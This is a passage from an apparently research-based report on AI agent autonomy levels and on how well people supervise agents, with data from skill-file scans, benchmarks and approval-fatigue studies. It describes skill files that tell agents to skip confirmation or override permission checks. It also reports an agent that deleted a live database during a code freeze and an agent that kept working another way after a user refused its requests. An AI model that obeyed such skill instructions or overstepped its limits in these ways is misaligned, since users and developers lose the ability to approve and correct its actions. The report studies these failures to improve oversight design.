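Enforcement matters because other people can change how an agent behaves after its developer releases it. Many agents load "skills", reusable instructions for particular tasks, which people share and copy online. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English skill files from public GitHub repositories for instructions that loosen human oversight, such as those telling an agent to push code without confirmation.

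About 88,000 files, or one in seventeen, contained at least one instruction that loosens oversight. More files, 16.9 percent, had instructions that tighten it, such as waiting for explicit approval before deploying. Among the loosening instructions in a hand-labelled sample, a third used settings that suppress permission prompts or override checks, more than a quarter told the agent to skip confirmation, and 16 percent told it to keep going where it might otherwise stop. Seventy percent applied unconditionally rather than only under certain conditions, such as in a test environment.

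These figures are estimates. Sanko and Tian used a list of phrases to find possible instructions, labelled about 2,100 of them with the help of an AI model, and trained a classifier to label the rest. In a test, the classifier found 61 percent of the loosening instructions, and 70 percent of its flags were correct. The phrase list missed many other instructions, so the true number of files is probably higher. But some of the instructions are mild, such as telling an agent not to stop at the first failure.

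Most people who write these instructions probably just want to avoid interruptions. But the instructions are more common in skills that can do more damage. Skills that run shell commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such an instruction, compared with other skills with as much content about oversight.

This is a serious problem for a level fixed by the developer. Suppose a company releases a Level 4 coding agent that asks before it publishes new code, and a user installs a skill that instructs the agent to publish without confirmation. If the agent follows the instruction, the user changes from an approver to an observer for that action, perhaps without knowing it. The skill's author made that choice, not the developer or the user. Sanko and Tian studied the contents of the files but not how agents act on them, so their results don't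 show how often this happens.

Some checkpoints are built into the software that runs the agent, while others are only instructions telling the agent to stop and ask. A skill can cancel these instructions, and it can sometimes bypass a built-in checkpoint by telling the agent to use a setting that overrides it. The developer can therefore guarantee an autonomy level only if it depends on checkpoints that the agent cannot switch off.

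Skills would also make autonomy certificates hard to maintain. A certificate covers the agent's prompts, and a skill adds to them, so on a strict reading the certificate would lapse whenever a user installed a new skill. No issuer could renew certificates that often. A more practical certificate would cover only the built-in checkpoints, and the issuer would test whether they still work when a skill tells the agent to skip them.

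Inspecting an agent's code before release would not reveal skills that users add later, so someone would have to check those skills separately. Existing security scanners are poor at finding instructions that loosen oversight because they look for malicious content. The better of the two scanners that Sanko and Tian tested found 46 percent of these instructions, and 27 percent of its flags were correct. When the researchers asked the scanner's AI model about oversight instead, it found 61 percent, and 71 percent of its flags were correct. Reviewers could start with the most widely copied skills, since 2.4 percent of the groups of near-identical skills with loosening instructions account for half of all copies.

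## Agent frameworks with more than one dimension

Organisations that give an agent a single autonomy level usually record other properties too. ExxonMobil, for example, rates capability separately, and TrustX adds scores for data sensitivity and reversibility. Some researchers have built several dimensions into the framework itself, or set levels for units smaller than a whole agent. Both approaches keep ordered levels but drop the idea that one scale can describe everything.

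### Automation and human control on separate axes

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replaces one-dimensional levels with a diagram that has computer automation on one axis and human control on the other. The table gives some of his examples.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Digital camera, lift |
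| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman usually wants designers to aim for the top right, but he accepts exceptions. An airbag has to inflate too quickly for a person to approve it, and people play the piano partly for the pleasure of mastering it.

A phone camera combines high automation with high user control. The camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture and decides what to photograph. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person. The Boeing 737 MAX had automation without that kind of control. Its designers believed that one automatic system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots had no training in overriding it.

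Shneiderman also describes four pumps that give patients pain medicine, one for each quadrant. The simplest drips a fixed dose. A more automated pump sets doses based on the time of day and readings from body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A third lets patients squeeze a trigger for more medicine, but prevents overdoses by locking the trigger between doses, typically for 6 to 10 minutes, and capping the total. In the design he prefers, patients still squeeze the trigger, but software sets the dose and explains any limits, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

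Patients have less say over dose size in this last design than in the third, but they get explanations, and the staff gain control they did not have before. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than Shneiderman's. More automation need not reduce people's overall control, but someone may still lose control of a particular decision, and a point on the diagram does not show who loses control or over which decision.

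Other writers still use the diagram. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls the two lopsided failures "over-automation" and "over-control". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) relabels the automation axis "AI autonomy" and treats high autonomy with high human control as the ideal. If autonomy means operating without user involvement, the two can coexist only if control means being able to step in, whether or not anyone does. People must also have enough time to step in. The paper's example of excessive autonomy is a trading algorithm that could destabilise a market before any trader could react.

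### Four ratings for one agent

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write that an agent can gain autonomy only if others direct or oversee it less often and less strongly, a trade-off that Shneiderman rejects. They think a single scale leaves out too much, so they rate each agent on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They call the result an "agentic profile" and want regulators to use it to match safeguards to agents.

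The framework defines autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control, so an agent's autonomy depends partly on its ability, not only on its design. Its six levels of autonomy are adapted from the levels of driving automation. The "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group but sometimes another AI system.

| Step | What the agent can do | What the principal does |
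|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Only what the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
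| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

Efficacy is the agent's ability to perceive and change its environment. It depends on how much the agent can change and on how much the environment matters to people. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output.

| Where the agent acts | Can only observe | Small impact | Substantial impact | Near-total control |
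|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Through people (mediated) | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Directly on physical things | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Goal complexity runs from GC.0, where the agent has no goal, to GC.5, where it can generate its own goals without limit. Generality runs from G.0, where the agent has no ability in any domain, to G.5, where it can perform every human cognitive task. The profiles of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and a Waymo driverless car show how the ratings combine.

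| Dimension | AlphaGo | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: chooses its moves alone, but people start and end games and fix technical problems | A.4: drives itself, but may ask people for help in unusual cases |
| Efficacy | E.1: affects only a simulated game | E.4: moves through real traffic, where many effects are irreversible |
| Goal complexity | GC.2: one goal, winning, through a complicated sequence of moves | GC.4: balances safety, speed and comfort while it plans routes and avoids obstacles |
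| Generality | G.1: Go only | G.2: the related tasks of driving and navigation |

AlphaGo has the same A.3 rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated with its tools switched on. A regulator who saw only that rating would treat a board-game program like an assistant that can operate a browser. Claude's other ratings, E.3, GC.4 and G.3, distinguish it from AlphaGo.

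Each dimension also bears on a different safeguard. An agent's autonomy helps people decide how closely to monitor it, and its efficacy helps them decide how much damage to prepare for. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is pursuing the right aim. An evaluator can compare a summarising tool's output with summaries that people wrote, but has no reference answer for a long plan with many trade-offs. Generality helps regulators judge whether rules for one industry are enough.

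The profile addresses the criticism that a single number hides too much, but its autonomy scale has the same faults as earlier scales. The step from A.1 to A.2 adds tasks, which overlaps with the generality dimension, while the step from A.3 to A.4 brings in circumstances. AlphaGo arguably fits A.4 because it plays entire games by itself. None of the four dimensions measures how reliably the agent works, so a reader cannot tell from a profile whether the agent's freedom is justified or people trust it too much.

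The efficacy matrix fits software agents badly. An agent that transfers money or deletes a database has real consequences, acts without a human intermediary and handles no physical objects, so its environment is not simulated, mediated or physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use an AI that executes market trades worth millions to explain why efficacy matters, but their matrix has no obvious row for it.

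They present the matrix as a rough guide and say that all four dimensions still need consistent measures. Lassiter and Bent have collected candidate measures for a similar scheme with five dimensions. One scores an agent's tool use by giving 1 point for the best choice, subtracting 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, then dividing the total by the number of opportunities.

Even a well-measured profile would go out of date, because new tools, memory or a much larger group of users can change it while the underlying model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore favour reassessing each deployment regularly.

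### Depth and breadth in computer tasks

A benchmark can produce ratings from test results instead of judgement. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 416 everyday computer tasks in 15 applications by automation level and by breadth. The agents tested saw only screenshots and used a virtual mouse and keyboard.

At L1 the user specifies each operation, and at L2 the user gives a goal and the agent plans the steps in predictable conditions. An L3 agent must also handle unexpected events such as pop-ups. An L4 agent breaks a large goal into parts and coordinates several applications, and an L5 agent offers help before anyone asks. The benchmark has no L5 tasks. An agent's breadth can range from one scenario (such as managing a calendar) to several scenarios in one domain (such as office work) to most of six domains.

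The table shows success rates for three of the ten AI systems and for people. UI-TARS-72B is a model trained to operate graphical interfaces. In the combined system, GPT-4o plans and GUI-Actor-7B finds where to click.

| | L1 (25 tasks) | L2 (234 tasks) | L3 (115 tasks) | L4 (42 tasks) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
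| GPT-4o with GUI-Actor-7B | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

Gemini's 2.4 percent at L4 represents one completed task, and the other nine systems completed none. Agents at this level filled in forms before reading the emails that contained the information, or did the arithmetic themselves instead of opening the provided calculator. At L2, one agent deleted the whole browsing history when the user wanted to delete only the YouTube entries.

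*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4 percent on OSWorld, the earlier benchmark that supplied 61 percent of OS-MAP's tasks. Chen and colleagues adapted those tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large for OS-MAP's 2025 results to describe current agents.

The human scores are more useful for judging the framework, because people also did worse at each successive level even though their freedom did not change. This suggests that OS-MAP's levels measure task difficulty. The agents also worked alone at every level, except that they could call a simulated user for login details. The benchmark therefore tests self-sufficiency but provides little information about self-directedness.

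The order of difficulty was also less regular for machines than for people. Gemini did slightly better at L2 than at L1, but L1 had only 25 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. Another explanation is that L1 tests precise clicking, and general-purpose models often tried to type a web address or a command instead.

Separating depth from breadth still helps, as a framework without that separation shows. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, put agents that manage, prepare and analyse data on one scale modelled on the driving levels:

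- L0: people do everything.
- L1: the agent answers questions or suggests code, and people run and check it.
- L2: the agent uses tools and learns from the results, within a workflow that people designed.
- L3: the agent designs its own workflows for a wide range of data tasks, under supervision.
- L4: the agent finds problems worth solving and handles them without supervision.
- L5: the agent invents new methods.

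To move from L2 to L3, an agent must design its own workflows and do so for many kinds of task. Alpha-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, searches for a good sequence of actions and so depends less on a fixed workflow. Zhu and colleagues keep it at L2, partly because it relies on search rules and partly because its actions suit only that task. A later version that designed its own workflows but still handled only database queries would meet half the definition of L3, while on OS-MAP's two dimensions it could be deep and narrow.

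Zhu and colleagues rate the leading systems "Proto-L3". The level doesn't show how many kinds of task a system covers, but a separate table does, for nine kinds of data task. The last step, up from L4, has a similar problem, because inventing methods requires more ability than L4 but no more freedom.

The single scale for data agents suits its main purpose better than these objections suggest. Companies and researchers were using "data agent" for everything from a chatbot that writes a query to a system that runs a whole analysis. The scale distinguishes between these systems. A buyer who learns that a product is at L1 knows that people still have to run and check its work. The scale is less useful for choosing between two systems that are both approaching L3.

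### A maximum level for each action

The 2012 defence review objected mainly to giving a whole system one level. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, avoids this by setting a maximum level for each class of action. The proposal covers AI that writes software, defends it and tests it for weaknesses. Its scale starts at L0, where a person performs the action, and the table gives an example of an action capped at each higher level.

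| Maximum level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, advisory | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts. | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system whose idea of "normal" an attacker may have shaped |
| L2, approved | The machine acts after a person approves that action. | Attacking a live system to test it |
| L3, bounded | The machine acts within limits that people set beforehand. A person can veto or stop it and checks a sample afterwards. | Attacking an isolated copy of the system |
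| L4, full | The machine acts; people hear about it later or not at all. | Feeding unusual inputs to software in an isolated test environment |

The same testing agent could therefore work at L2, L3 and L4 in one afternoon. Some decisions, such as changing what the software is supposed to do, stay with people however capable the agent is.

L3 partly fills the gap between approver and observer in the five user roles, because the person has a veto. But L3 does not require the machine to announce each action in time for someone to object, so it gives the person a weaker safeguard than level 6 of the 1978 scale.

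Five criteria set the maximum level: how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. L4 requires minor harm, quick and automatic reversal, a good check and little exposure to attackers. An urgent action can reach L3 if it is easy to reverse or check.

A second AI model does not automatically count as an independent check, because it may miss the same flaws that the first one tends to make. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

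$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{escape}}}{P_{\text{emit}} \times P_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{emit}}$ is the share of the builder's outputs that contain a flaw, $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of independently planted flaws that the checker misses, and $P_{\text{escape}}$ is the share of the builder's outputs that are flawed and still pass. Suppose 10 percent of outputs have a flaw and the checker misses 20 percent of planted flaws. If the two fail independently, 2 percent of outputs should be flawed and still pass. If 6 percent do, the ratio is 3, and the checker misses this builder's flaws three times as often as it misses planted ones.

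Autonomy levels should be assigned to an action and its setting, because the same command can warrant L4 on a disposable copy of a database and L2 on the live one. The difference mattered in 2025, when an agent deleted a live database during a publicised trial of a coding platform, although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The company responded by automatically separating development data from live data, improving data recovery, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

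Ghanem does not want people to approve everything. In the final of a 2025 DARPA contest, whose rules banned human help, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those, and discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. Holding all security agents to a single cautious level would have ruled out that work as well as attacks on live systems.

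Ghanem argues for the proposal but reports no experiment to test it. The rule also needs correcting, because L3 is defined as a level for reversible actions, yet its criteria allow an urgent, irreversible action if a good check exists. Each organisation has to decide what counts as minor harm or a good check. Assigning levels to single actions can also miss dangerous combinations. For example, an agent with separate permissions to read customer records and send email could leak data by using both.

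### Folding two axes into one ladder

Extra dimensions make a framework harder to remember and agents harder to rank. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four six-step scales, which allow 1,296 profiles. They rate the Waymo car above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but below it on generality, so a law with stricter rules for "higher" agents would have to specify how much each dimension counts.

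In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that debates about coding agents confuse how much freedom a programmer gives one agent with how well the programmer coordinates many. He gives each its own axis, "agency" and "orchestration", and writes that the features of current coding tools do not fit on a single ladder. He still puts both axes on one ladder, because it is simpler and because orchestration matters only near the top.

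At Level 0 the agent makes suggestions, and at Level 1 it acts but asks before doing anything consequential. At Level 2 it takes on a bounded task, and at Level 3 it works towards a measurable goal. At Level 4 many agents work in parallel, and at Level 5 a manager agent assigns the work and brings in people only for exceptions.

This scale is easy to remember and probably describes how many programmers come to use agents, but it doesn't fit anyone who moves along only one axis. A programmer who runs ten agents and approves every consequential command is at Level 1 for agency and Level 4 for orchestration. Osmani also recommends parallel agents for work that is mostly reading. Those agents are at Level 4, but they could do less damage than one Level 3 agent that keeps rewriting code until a page loads faster. A higher level therefore doesn't always mean more freedom for each agent, or more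 risk.

Osmani's own safety advice is to move up one axis at a time, so a programmer who follows it has to go back to the two axes. He also treats risk separately from the ladder. A change to a payment system with strong tests and an easy way to undo it can justify more autonomy than a documentation task with no reliable source to check against. He wants each run to start with a written contract that states the agent's goal, scope, permissions and budget, when it must stop, what evidence it must produce and whom it should contact if it has problems. The contract restores much of the detail the ladder leaves out, but someone has to write one for every job.

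## How well people supervise at higher levels

Most levels of autonomy leave a person something to do, such as approving actions or watching for mistakes, and a developer who picks one of these levels relies on the person to do it reasonably well. Researchers have tested how well people supervise machines since long before AI agents existed, and in 2026 several groups published data on people supervising agents.

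### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were looking for the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while the automation works but make failures worse, because people lose track of what is happening and struggle to take over. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. With more automation, surgeons should work faster and more accurately when the software works correctly, but do worse when it makes an error.

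The experiments measured different things on different tasks, so the researchers converted the results to ranks. Doing the task by hand was rank 0. Within an experiment, one system ranked above another if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, automated a later stage, or both. The four stages run from acquiring information to carrying out the action. The researchers also ranked the outcomes, counting two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings run in the same order and −1 if they run in opposite orders. For example, if situation awareness fell with every step up in automation, tau would be −1.

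| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Perhaps lower, but not statistically significant |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |

The clearest result was the benefit while the automation worked. The drawbacks varied more between experiments. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Ranks also leave out the size of an effect, so a small but statistically significant drop counted as much as a disastrous one.

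The trade-off seemed largest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments compared these two kinds of system. The average tau was 0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed, although only two of the six measured performance after a failure. The researchers advised designers who worry about failures to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They doubted the common advice that a medium level is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk.

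An approver is already on the risky side of that line, because the agent chooses the actions.

### Tests with nuclear plant operators

Jamieson and Skraaning criticised these experiments in the 2018 debate for relying on students. Only four of the 18 tested anyone else, and one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of the three found that it changed with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the lumberjack effect might predict what happens in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they doubted that it applied to complex work, which they consider a different kind of work.

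Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had their own evidence from realistic simulators of nuclear power plants. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalysed four studies from 1998 to 2009. In the 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with any system failures. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when operators had lost touch with the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the decline they had expected was absent.

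The 1998 study raised a more basic difficulty, which is how to determine the level of automation. Experts had sorted six scenarios by level, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the result by measuring how often and for how long automatic devices acted and people had to stand in for them. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. Attempts to infer an agent's level from its activity log could run into the same problem.

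The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of an operating procedure the computer carried out. In the first, most participants were engineers who worked alone. They handled routine tasks more efficiently with more automation, but their situation awareness, their workload and their performance after a failure did not change.

The second study tested licensed crews and became the main evidence against the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that the crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

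Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested their prediction, because a valve failed to close while the automated procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage faults should not make them worse at it unless the system itself fails. They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important but not what those readings currently were. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' ratings of their own difficulty in staying involved did fit the lumberjack effect.

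Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the awareness measure, which had picked up differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. That answers one objection, but the one about the valve matters more for AI agents. People supervise an agent largely because it may make a mistake, and the automation in this experiment made none. Still, the result shows that trained professionals can hand over more of a task without losing track of it. Users of AI agents probably know their work better than the students knew their laboratory tasks, but few have trained to supervise the way nuclear crews do.

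### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026 it asked the user before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users. It counts interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

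| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users | Change on the scale of user roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | From approver towards observer |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% | Away from observer, towards consultant or collaborator |

The two changes point in opposite directions, so no single level describes these users. An observer can only read a log or shut the agent down, whereas an experienced Claude Code user stops the agent, corrects it and lets it continue. Averaging the two changes would place the user near the approver level, a role they have largely given up. Describing these users requires measuring at least how often the agent waits for permission and how often the user steps in without being asked.

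Anthropic explains the pattern as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but there are more mundane explanations. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one at the prompt, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. New users start with the default setting, and some take time to change it. People who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the product enough to continue.

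An interruption is weak evidence that somebody caught a mistake, because people interrupt agents for many reasons. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that experienced users step in when something seems unusual. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. In other cases, they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

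A careful user has less to correct when an agent makes fewer mistakes, so more intervention does not always mean better supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's data as a sign that oversight changes form as users gain experience, rather than disappearing. This is right about what users do, but the interruption rate can't show whether the new form of oversight works as well, because it doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

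Users also divide the decisions unevenly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to judge who had made each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The typical user is therefore closely involved in planning but little more than an observer during execution. A prompt from a novice in the subject typically led to five actions by the agent, and a prompt from an expert led to twelve. This does not necessarily mean that experts gave up more control, because their prompts may have given enough direction to cover the additional actions.

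### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of whether users catch dangerous actions. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up by a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

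They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published figures are enough to calculate how many commands both stopped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
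| **Automated check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5 percent. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent.

The testers also got worse as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People call this decline approval fatigue, because users who repeatedly see the same kind of request start approving it without reading it. But fatigue cannot be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start.

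Outside the experiment, Claude Code users reject 3 percent of single permission requests and 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Closer examination probably explains part of the gap, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Most commands are safe, so even a perfectly careful user would approve most of them, whereas people can reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

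The information users see may also be part of the explanation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the approval screens of existing products and found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most prompts show a raw command on a single line. Users can judge a plan by reading it, but to judge a command they may need to know what a script does.

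Many users no longer see most permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A certificate classifying this product's user as an approver would be wrong about those sessions.

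The test has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. None of the testers' own code was at risk, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People working on their own projects might check more carefully, but they might also be in more of a hurry.

Weak evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

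Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted the main conclusion. He wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely, but he noted that auto mode had let 11 percent of the dangerous actions through.

### Independent studies of approval fatigue

Researchers outside Anthropic found the same tendency among people who use agents for software work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. People tend to overstate their diligence, so they may review requests less carefully than they reported.

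About three-quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. Sixty-nine percent also interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, and 52 percent checked the result at the end. This supports Anthropic's account of users who monitor agents instead of approving their actions, though 40 percent also said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The respondents were volunteers, some from online communities about AI agents, so they may hold stronger opinions than most users.

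One practitioner refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that such trouble can arise because an action may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. Someone who sees one command at a time may approve each without realising what they do together.

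*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the user got a prompt but could learn little from it (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they do not show how often approval prevents damage.

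*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the best independent experiment, in which 113 people in the US who do not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

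Yan compared three arrangements. Some participants had to approve each action. For others, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, marking each rule "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Approval rate when the person saw an excess action |
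|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model passes on some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who saw fewer prompts did no better, which suggests that the number of prompts is not the only problem. In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, so they could have refused every one, but they approved nearly half.

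The rules did worst because most people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Selection explains some of the difference in approval rates, since people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. It cannot explain all of it, because even when the total includes actions the rules blocked, 60 percent of the excess actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40 percent among people who decided on each action individually. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

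Sixty percent is far better than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test, but the tasks were very different. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount of money or the recipient, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many good ones. Some of Yan's excess actions were also fairly harmless. When people approved every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have wanted it to, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

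### Is a lower level always safer?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that sends five hundred. Every routine request uses up some of the attention that the reviewer will need for a dangerous one, so the second safeguard may be less safe, even though most people would call it safer.

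Adding permission prompts lowers an agent's autonomy, but the evidence suggests that it may not lower the risk by much. It can even increase the risk if the prompts lead people to switch off the whole system or to stop watching the agent in other ways. Some widely used risk ratings assume that requiring approval makes an agent substantially safer. TrustX, for example, rates an agent with an approver as medium risk for autonomy and one with an observer as high. If the approver catches one dangerous command in seven, the two agents are much closer in risk than those ratings indicate.

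Sending people fewer but more suspicious requests may not be enough either. If an automated check flagged 89 percent of dangerous commands but left the decision to people who refuse 17 percent of those flagged, only about 15 percent of all dangerous commands would be stopped. That figure would be higher if people considered rare warnings more carefully than routine prompts, as they might, but Yan's participants approved nearly half of the excess actions even when a model had filtered out some of the routine ones. In Anthropic's test, the automated check did well because it could block an action without a person's agreement.

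These results are weaker evidence against the approver role as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it, where the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Claude Code's old default asked about each action, so Anthropic's testers had a much more tedious task. None of these studies tested people who get a handful of important requests a day, each with a clear explanation of what could go wrong. How much protection a well-designed Level 4 provides is therefore still unknown, and developers should not assume it is safe because of its name.

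The older experiments still give a reason to prefer some lower levels of autonomy. They suggest that people cope better with failures when they have been choosing the actions, as an operator or collaborator does and a user who clicks "approve" every ten seconds does not. Two products may therefore both claim to keep the user closely involved, even though only one keeps the user thinking about the work.

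Instead of adding approval prompts, developers can also limit what an agent can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report from Anthropic that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, cut prompts by 84 percent. The agent then has more autonomy but can do less damage, as long as the sandbox is set up correctly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the remaining prompts show whether the user can undo the action, and that software not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just have been tired.

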